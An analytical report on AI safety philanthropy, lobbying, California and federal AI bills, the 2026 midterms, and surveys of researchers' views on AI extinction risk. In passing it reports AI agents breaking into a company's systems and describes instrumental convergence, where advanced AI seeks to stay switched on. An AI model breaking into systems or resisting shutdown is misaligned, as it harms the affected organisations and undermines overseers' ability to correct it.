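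The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September. Johnston also cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI gained more importance to the public in one week than in the previous year. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

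Some critics think the resignation was a planned media campaign. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades and thinks the argument that AI will cause human extinction is wrong, makes the fullest case. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) writes that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which has reportedly taken effective altruist grants. He adds that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022. His source is a think tank's reading of the foundation's filings, and he concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

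Pirate Wires then reported that the public relations firm DEY., which represents several well-known AI safety advocates, had booked Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said he was not working with any outside organisation. The story relies on unnamed sources, at least in the summary that SmokingJoe (2026) reposted on the forum Free Republic.

If all of this is true, Coxon was already worried about AI before he joined the labs and had professional help with the press, whereas many reports presented him as a programmer who was frightened by what he saw. But it would not show that anybody told him to resign. Goertzel himself says Coxon left two months before his shares vested, and a student scholarship four years earlier is a weak explanation for giving them up.

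Coxon's account of self-improvement also matches the companies' reports. Anthropic said in September that AI led more than a quarter of its research and development (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). METR estimated in November that the pace of improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the work (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*). Evidence of this kind cannot confirm a forecast of extinction, but the process Coxon described was already under way when he described it, which nobody could say about GPT-2 in 2019.

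### California's safety bills

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious attempt to turn such warnings into American law. Its three sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode, a youth-led group that has since also taken money from AI risk donors; and Economic Security Action California, which came from outside the AI risk world.

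The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to:

- write and follow a safety plan
- be able to shut the model down
- hire outside auditors from 2026
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to do this.

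AI researchers split over the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while Andrew Ng, LeCun and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Li said it would harm academic research and models that anyone can download. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Karnofsky had imagined researchers uniting against regulation, but some of the most eminent were now asking for regulation.

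Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a company was using its model in a risky setting.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Li and Cuéllar, the future Anthropic trustee. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not require audits, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after its governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's.

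### Federal and European delays

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Industry campaign groups still want one national framework that would override state rules (The Next Web, 2026). A spokesman for the largest, Leading the Future, said it is very hard to protect people and encourage innovation "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion" (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). That complaint is reasonable if Congress then passes a national standard, but removing the state laws without one would leave developers with hardly any rules.

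Congress had not passed any of the several proposals to regulate AI by the November 2026 election. The best known was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Democrats feared that Republicans would try to push through a bill of their choosing in the short session after the vote, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

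The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 and then postponed much of it. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had delayed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies had complained about the cost, and the technical standards they needed were late.

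AI risk donors had little to do with those rules. The Commission proposed them in April 2021 because it was worried about product safety and discrimination. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a different part of the law, which covers general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT and has applied since August 2025.

### Whether donors caused harmful rules

Open Philanthropy's staff guessed in 2015 that funding the field would make bad regulation less likely. So far nobody has identified a harmful rule that exists because of AI risk donors. SB 1047, the strongest candidate, never took effect. SB 53 mostly makes large companies publish documents that several of them were already writing. But it has applied only since January 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

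Demand for regulation grew when Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of lab employees publicly took the risks seriously. The staff had expected the public to see less need for government if computer scientists did this. Their hope that careful policy work would improve the rules was more accurate, since SB 53 came out of an expert review. But that review took place because a governor had vetoed a bill from safety groups.

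The funders had also changed their minds about regulation. In 2015 they thought it was too early for anyone to call for it, but within a decade they were supporting groups that wrote it. People who consider SB 1047 a bad bill can fairly say that donors helped bring about what Open Philanthropy had warned of, and that a veto prevented the damage.

Safety bills may also have done harm less directly, by provoking the industry into attacking state regulation in general. The ten-year ban would have blocked state rules on deepfakes and children's chatbots, which have nothing to do with extinction. But state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and only a handful were about catastrophic risk, so companies would have had plenty of reason to want a single national law even if nobody had proposed SB 1047.

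### Policy fellows and a "manufactured" field

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in Congress and federal agencies through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Some fellows worked for legislators drafting AI bills. Critics said that a billionaire's foundation was steering Washington to focus on remote dangers and to adopt rules that suited the companies it had ties to. Horizon replied that Open Philanthropy had no say in where the fellows worked, and that Horizon did not choose them for their views on AI.

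Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that Open Philanthropy's own fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. Müller and Spielkamp conclude that this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels".

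The fellows had access to senators, but there is less evidence that they influenced policy. In their final report in May 2024, the senators mainly asked for $32 billion a year for AI research and proposed few binding rules. A fellow can still affect which experts a senator hears from, and no published report would reveal that.

Müller and Spielkamp also object to how many of these donors reason. If someone multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their rights. They think companies welcome this reasoning because preventing extinction "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". SB 1047 is evidence against their claim about companies, since the bill dealt almost entirely with catastrophes and most of the big AI companies fought it hard.

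Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, makes a broader accusation. In 2023 she mapped dozens of organisations working on extinction risk and argued that the field had not arisen organically, because effective altruists had spent about half a billion dollars building it. The sum is plausible, given Campos and Schiff's count of Open Philanthropy's grants. The donors would hardly deny paying to build the field, since that was their declared strategy.

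The word "manufactured" also suggests that people would not be worried without the money. But philanthropists paid for much of early bioethics too, and the ethical problems were real. Still, money affects how many people work on a question and which answers they hear most often, which is a good reason to check the field's claims with people its donors do not fund. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that AI experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those inside them, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the charge that the warnings are marketing, but a weaker one to Weiss-Blatt, who accuses donors, not companies.

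### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, repeated the accusation from within government, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting rules that help a company against its competitors. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported SB 53, whose main requirements exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a fair reply about start-ups, which Sacks had said he was defending, but a rule can also favour one large company over another.

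The campaign widened after Coxon resigned. Sacks called organisations with ties to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism." Forlini (2026) argues in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation were using the movement to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries could lead to legislation.

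Zachary Robinson, the former Anthropic trustee who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in the article that eNCA republished that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them". He said that for many years global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI had. That claim about past giving and a prediction Pirate Wires had made in August can both be true. Pirate Wires predicted that employees of AI companies would soon have well over $100 billion to give away and would route much of it through a few groups such as Coefficient Giving.

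Wang tried to prove that effective altruists had organised the July letter from lab employees. Some of the evidence is easy to check. The organisers disclosed that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Page Hedley, who helps lead Guidelight, has posted on the movement's forum since 2015 and also advises an institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving.

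Other parts of Wang's case are weaker:

- Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. But he held that job in 2024 and 2025, and FTX collapsed in 2022.
- Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. That institute exists to promote technological progress, so it is a strange place to look for a plot to slow it down.
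- Anthropic ranks high among the campaign contributors of two congressmen who put forward AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in. One of them was Ted Lieu, whose bill would require a way to shut down AI systems that go out of control. But Leading the Future, on the other side, spent $200,000 to support Lieu's co-sponsor.

Wang's evidence supports the modest conclusion that people who already knew one another and shared some funders organised the letter, which is how most petitions start. It does not show that the employees who signed were insincere or would otherwise have kept quiet.

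Johnston examined the critics in a similar way. He collected over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry campaign groups, though some were run by commentators with no known ties to the industry. Irwin and her colleagues later reported that the directors of one such group, Innovation Council Action, include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm.

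Johnston's conclusion has the same weakness as Wang's. He chose accounts that were already spreading the message, and people who share interests often post the same things on the same day without coordinating. Neither Johnston nor Wang shows that the people they studied were saying things they did not believe. Johnston acknowledges that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

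Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that favour regulation raised less, but they raised it faster than many people expected. The figures below come from Arizona Capitol Times and two 2026 Axios reports, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

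| Group | Aim | Money | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Lighter, national rules | Over $140 million raised | April |
| Meta's campaign groups | Friendly candidates for state office | $65 million available | August |
| California Leads (Meta and Google) | Influence in California | $10 million | August |
| Public First Action | Stronger oversight of AI | $80 million raised | June |

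By the end of June, Anthropic's $20 million was only a quarter of what Public First said it had raised, though Wang describes the group as primarily funded by Anthropic. Critics make a stronger argument when they point to the company's interest in the outcome. The researcher Molly White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the spending "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

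Fortune (2026) reported that pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million by June and the industry's groups $22 million, and that neither side had achieved much. The two sides opposed each other directly in one New York primary, where Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who lost. But the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

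Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October Leading the Future had received no new donations for a quarter, Conway was said to regret giving, and Brockman had withdrawn $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested. They thought its main mistake was misjudging voters. Public First's founder, Brad Carson, had made a similar point to NOTUS when his side had half as much money, saying he expected to win because he thought 85% of the public agreed with him.

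Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that industry groups did poorly while safety groups "won big". He expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires testing of the most powerful models, though Trump would have to sign it.

Hashim writes for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, so he is not a neutral judge of the safety groups. His evidence on the industry side is also thin, since Leading the Future was involved in only one competitive race that night, in South Carolina, and lost it. Any group that mostly backed Democrats would look successful in a Democratic landslide.

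Before the vote, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) were cautious in *Was this the AI election?* about how much AI mattered to it. They cited one national poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and another in which 3% called AI the country's biggest problem. Campaigns treated AI as more important than these polls suggested. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democrats' advertising, and one advertisement in Montana featured Christiano, the pioneer of RLHF, warning of human extinction. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI.

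The political attacks on AI safety appear not to have worked by the end of 2026. In a Politico poll from mid-September, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump voters thought it almost certain. A single poll can't show whether concern had risen, but the Blue Rose figures show that AI suddenly mattered more to people. In October, the administration itself set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess the risks. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who had called effective altruism's ideology "dangerous", got the job of arranging how companies report AI incidents.

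Donors were only partly responsible for this. They had funded many of the advocates and some of the research, so journalists and legislators had people to call when the subject became urgent. But AI agents had just broken into a company's systems, and voters were also angry about jobs and electricity bills.

That anger produced the rules closest to those Karnofsky feared in 2016. Voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, and Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. A ban on data centres holds back a hospital's diagnostic software along with the most dangerous models. It could also slow AI more than anything the safety groups have passed.

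## How machine learning researchers and the public responded

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers outside their own circle to talk about AI risk. They had spoken to 25 by May, when Karnofsky announced the new priority. About three-quarters of these conversations were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students and junior staff.

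The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, according to the announcement on Coefficient Giving's website. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the subject, and those who had a view generally supported the plan. Only a couple were highly sceptical, but a few prominent researchers whom the staff suspected of being sceptics declined to talk. If all ten researchers the staff didn't speak to had been strong sceptics, sceptics would have made up about a third of the group. Some of the 25 who did talk may also have been polite because a foundation was about to hand out research money.

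In 2016 most researchers seem to have been indifferent to AI risk rather than opposed to it, so funders had some goodwill to lose. Karnofsky warned in the same announcement that they could lose it through crude publicity.

Researchers who had heard of the cause were less friendly. According to *Superintelligence Risk Project*, written soon afterwards, they associated it with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI, and doubted that theory could make progress without real systems to test it on. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that the deductions were self-consistent but nobody was checking them against the world. Open Philanthropy could answer this objection to MIRI's methods by funding different research.

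### Support for safety research since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who published at leading machine learning conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the first three rounds. The surveys are the best evidence on whether AI risk donors alienated researchers, but two of those donors, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which mostly gives away Tallinn's money), paid for the work.

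In one question, respondents said how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, with such research defined as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, not at improving what AI can do. In another, they were asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

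| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Wanted safety research to have more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Number who answered that question | 167 | 263 | 1,329 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Gave that outcome at least a 10% chance | – | 48% | 38% |

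The share of researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority than it had at the time rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. The samples were small, giving a margin of error of about ten points either way on that change, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The rise is more impressive because society was already paying more attention to safety in 2022 than in 2016. Even in 2016, only 12% wanted less safety research, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

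AI Impacts finished its 2022 survey in early August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ran the next one in October 2023. The two open letters and the loudest public alarm about AI up to that point came between the surveys. If alarm made researchers hostile to safety work, as Karnofsky warned it might, their support for it should have fallen, but it stayed about the same.

The alarm did not make researchers more afraid of extinction either. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and fewer of them put the chance at 10% or more. They had become somewhat less optimistic between 2016 and 2022, when their median estimate of the chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%. They became keener on safety research even though their median estimate of an extremely bad outcome did not rise, perhaps because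 the definition of that research was broad enough to include work on many ordinary faults in AI systems.

Other answers show that this goodwill has limits. In 2023, 55% of respondents thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, down from 59% the year before. Most rated the problem of AI doing exactly what people ask for, rather than what they want, as very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. They were also split on what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing slower progress and 39% choosing faster.

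### What low response rates do to the comparison

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk were probably less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to take part, and that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. It adds that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. This last point is the most convincing, because such people are unlikely to have taken part to promote the cause.

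AI Impacts knows of researchers who refused to take its survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might make up about 10% of nonrespondents, though AI Impacts thinks this is too high. Even if the 10% figure is right and all of them opposed giving safety research more priority, true support in 2023 would have been about 64% instead of 70%, assuming the other nonrespondents had similar views to those who answered.

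A larger bias could still distort the trend. Suppose the 2016 sample was representative and opinion never changed. For the survey to show 70% support in 2023 when true support was still 49%, supporters of safety research would have had to be about 2.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. AI Impacts measured smaller differences in response rates between demographic groups. Women, for instance, took part at about two-thirds of the average rate. A growing bias may therefore account for some of the rise since 2016, but probably not all of it.

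The change of sample in 2023 seems to matter less, because authors from the original two conferences answered much like those from the four added venues. But the original conferences had grown several times larger since 2016, and many of the people who answered in 2022 were new to the field. The rise may therefore reflect newcomers who were already more sympathetic, rather than researchers changing their minds.

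The level of risk is much less certain than the trend. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI, and their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when participants saw examples of other unlikely events. AI Impacts used the same wording in each round, so its figures can be compared with one another, but "5%" may mean little more than "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

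### The newer surveys

The main challenge to this picture comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL). They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides their other concerns. In June and July 2024 they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

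Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came up in 11%, other misuse in 10%, misinformation in 9%, lost jobs in 7% and hype in 5%. Hype was the main worry of 10% of researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, compared with 2% of those who did.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started it, while AI Impacts reports 4%, which counts only the 4,260 responses analysed. Respondents were not paid, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. Most respondents worked at universities, and some only applied AI to other sciences or studied its effects on society.

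Someone can give extinction a 10% chance in the long run and still worry most about deepfakes this year, so Karanam goes too far in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering that the team's survey "suggests not". The UCL and AI Impacts results are compatible if many researchers take extinction seriously but few consider it their top concern. For the early funders, this means researchers may support safety research in general and still resent a public debate dominated by extinction.

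*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that found both concern and skepticism. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, and 111 responded. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% said people generally overstate catastrophic risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

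The least concerned people in Field's survey were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that clearer explanations might help. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Familiarity with the term also partly reflects whether someone mixes with safety researchers, and Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through a fellowship he belonged to.

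O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two other surveys. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of 8%, and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

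Surveys from 2026 also covered catastrophe, but with broader groups of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collected forecasts in May and June from a panel that included people from outside machine learning. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

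The 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* were gloomier, judging that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They used the Delphi method, giving their judgements over several rounds and seeing the group's results in between. People willing to rate dangers over several rounds may be more worried than most, and a catastrophe in one of these areas need not threaten humanity's survival.

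None of these panels can extend the AI Impacts trend, because the people and the questions were different. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon".

### Famous critics and famous converts

Some eminent researchers are openly contemptuous of warnings about AI catastrophe. Field notes that Yann LeCun puts the probability of one at effectively zero. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction so that regulation would protect them from open-source competitors.

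Ng's complaint resembles the hostility Karnofsky predicted. But Ng made his joke about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, before Open Philanthropy had awarded more than a few AI grants and before any legislature was considering rules for advanced models. He was already a sceptic, and the prospect of regulation seems to have given him a new argument and a stronger reason to use it. Neither man's opposition is good evidence that publicity turned friendly researchers into enemies.

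Two researchers at least as eminent became more worried instead. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Yoshua Bengio's estimate, also from 2023, of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

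Donors deserve only a little credit for this. Bengio's group had received an Open Philanthropy grant years earlier, and safety researchers had already written down the arguments that Hinton and Bengio later adopted. But both men attributed their change of mind mainly to how quickly language models had improved. *An International Agreement* also overstates the level of agreement when it claims a "broad consensus" on the threat of catastrophe, since respondents to Field's survey were close to evenly split on whether people exaggerate that threat.

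Conference papers are another sign of acceptance. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 992 the year before. This category includes fairness and privacy as well as safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that research on AI safety, broadly defined, grew 315% between 2017 and 2022 but still made up only about 2% of all AI research.

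Ideas once associated with MIRI have also reached the main conferences. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the largest in the field, scheduled a 2026 workshop on self-improving AI, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The 25 leading researchers interviewed for that study, from companies and universities, disagreed about whether self-improvement could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI builds a better one faster than the last. The workshop shows that the subject has become respectable, but researchers may attend to learn how to build such systems as well as how to control them.

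### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

The AI safety field has its worst relations with AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the poor treatment of workers who label data. Many of them think the safety field takes money and attention from work on these harms by dwelling on speculative ones.

Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. When Hinton left Google in 2023, a CNN interviewer asked him about critics such as Gebru who had spoken out earlier. He said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of AI taking over. Meredith Whittaker, who had organised protests at Google before she left in 2019, criticised him for not having supported those colleagues when it might have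 helped them.

In a November 2022 essay for *Wired*, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru argued that rich funders had used the name of safety to draw students and money into a race to build ever larger models. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideologies that includes effective altruism, and those ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. That history explains some of the anger, but it doesn't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. Her point about the race is harder to dismiss, since many people in the safety field now make it too.

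AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one community, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. Some separation is normal, because specialists in fairness and in deceptive AI use different methods. But so few people connect the two groups that a quarrel between a handful of them could cut off much of the contact.

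Early funders did not expect this. Karnofsky had worried about researchers who disliked regulation, but ethics researchers mostly want more of it, and many consider AI companies more harmful than Open Philanthropy did in 2016. Open Philanthropy's staff had decided to focus on potential global catastrophes, partly because other people were already working on harms such as lost jobs. This division of work was defensible, but it meant that donors funded a new field alongside the existing one instead of joining it.

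### Who feels excluded from the safety field

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) took a sociological approach to the AI safety field in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that its web forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. For example, a student might discover the cause on a forum, get career advice from people who share its assumptions, win a prize funded by those people and then produce research that the forum cites. Many young fields could work this way, but in AI safety a few donors paid for most of these steps.

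In *AI safety for everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published research and found a great deal of work on the faults of present systems, such as how easily small changes to an input can fool them. They warn that tying the word "safety" to extinction may exclude people who do such work and make those who doubt forecasts of extinction resist safety measures in general. Karnofsky had a similar fear, that researchers might come to take all work on risk less seriously. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not measure how many people have stayed away.

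Surveys suggest that AI safety leaders see a greater risk of catastrophe than machine learning researchers do. Fifty-nine people who attended a meeting of AI safety leaders in February 2026 gave a median 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100. The median in AI Impacts' surveys of machine learning researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The gap may exist because safety specialists know more about the risk, but it may also reflect whom the organisers chose to invite.

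A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained of an "echo chamber". The commenter said the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Karnofsky had used the phrase "echo chamber" about his own advisers ten years earlier.

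### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Ethics researchers' complaint about attention is partly about the public's attention, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested that part. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about harms it is already causing, or about its benefits, then asked them how worried they were about different risks.

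Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about extinction.

With this many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large distraction effect. But people read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, which is very different from following years of news coverage. The experiments also did not test settings where attention is limited. A newspaper's front page has room for only a few stories, a legislature has time for only a few bills, and a foundation that gives $1 million to one group cannot give the same money to another. Hoes and Gilardi's results are therefore evidence against the common accusation that talk of extinction distracts the public, but they leave open whether it crowds out other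 subjects among editors, legislators and donors.

Polls show broad public agreement with the warning, though the figures depend heavily on who answers. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence from the extinction statement. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) makes this comparison and also reports its own survey of people who attended a Harvard event on the subject, with matched answers from 89 people before and after the event. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no control group, so the study provides little evidence about how a warning affects people who are not already interested.

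Experts are sometimes more alarmed about AI than the public is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, while the median member of the public gave it 35%. This gap is some evidence against the idea that years of warnings left the public with a wildly exaggerated fear of AI.

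### False alarms and trust

Hoes and Gilardi measured the immediate effects of warnings, but the fear about premature alarm is that people will trust later warnings less if the predicted disaster has not come. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and most research on it concerns weather warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used records from 1986 to 2004 to compare parts of the United States where different shares of tornado warnings had been false. Where the share was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation between places), tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. People there were probably slower to take shelter because they had sat through many false alarms. Places with more false alarms may also differ in ways the study could not account for, but the effect is large and concerns deaths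 rather than opinions.

A laboratory study, LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), found a more modest effect. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated before a freeze cost much more. Participants who received many false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference, but telling people the probability of a freeze improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

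A false alarm sometimes does little damage. In 1996 officials told people on the Carolina coast to leave before Hurricane Bertha and again, less than two months later, before Hurricane Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that among residents who had faced both orders, the first, which many of them had not needed, had little influence on how they responded to the second. The residents relied on several sources of information and seemed to accept that forecasters cannot be sure of a storm's path.

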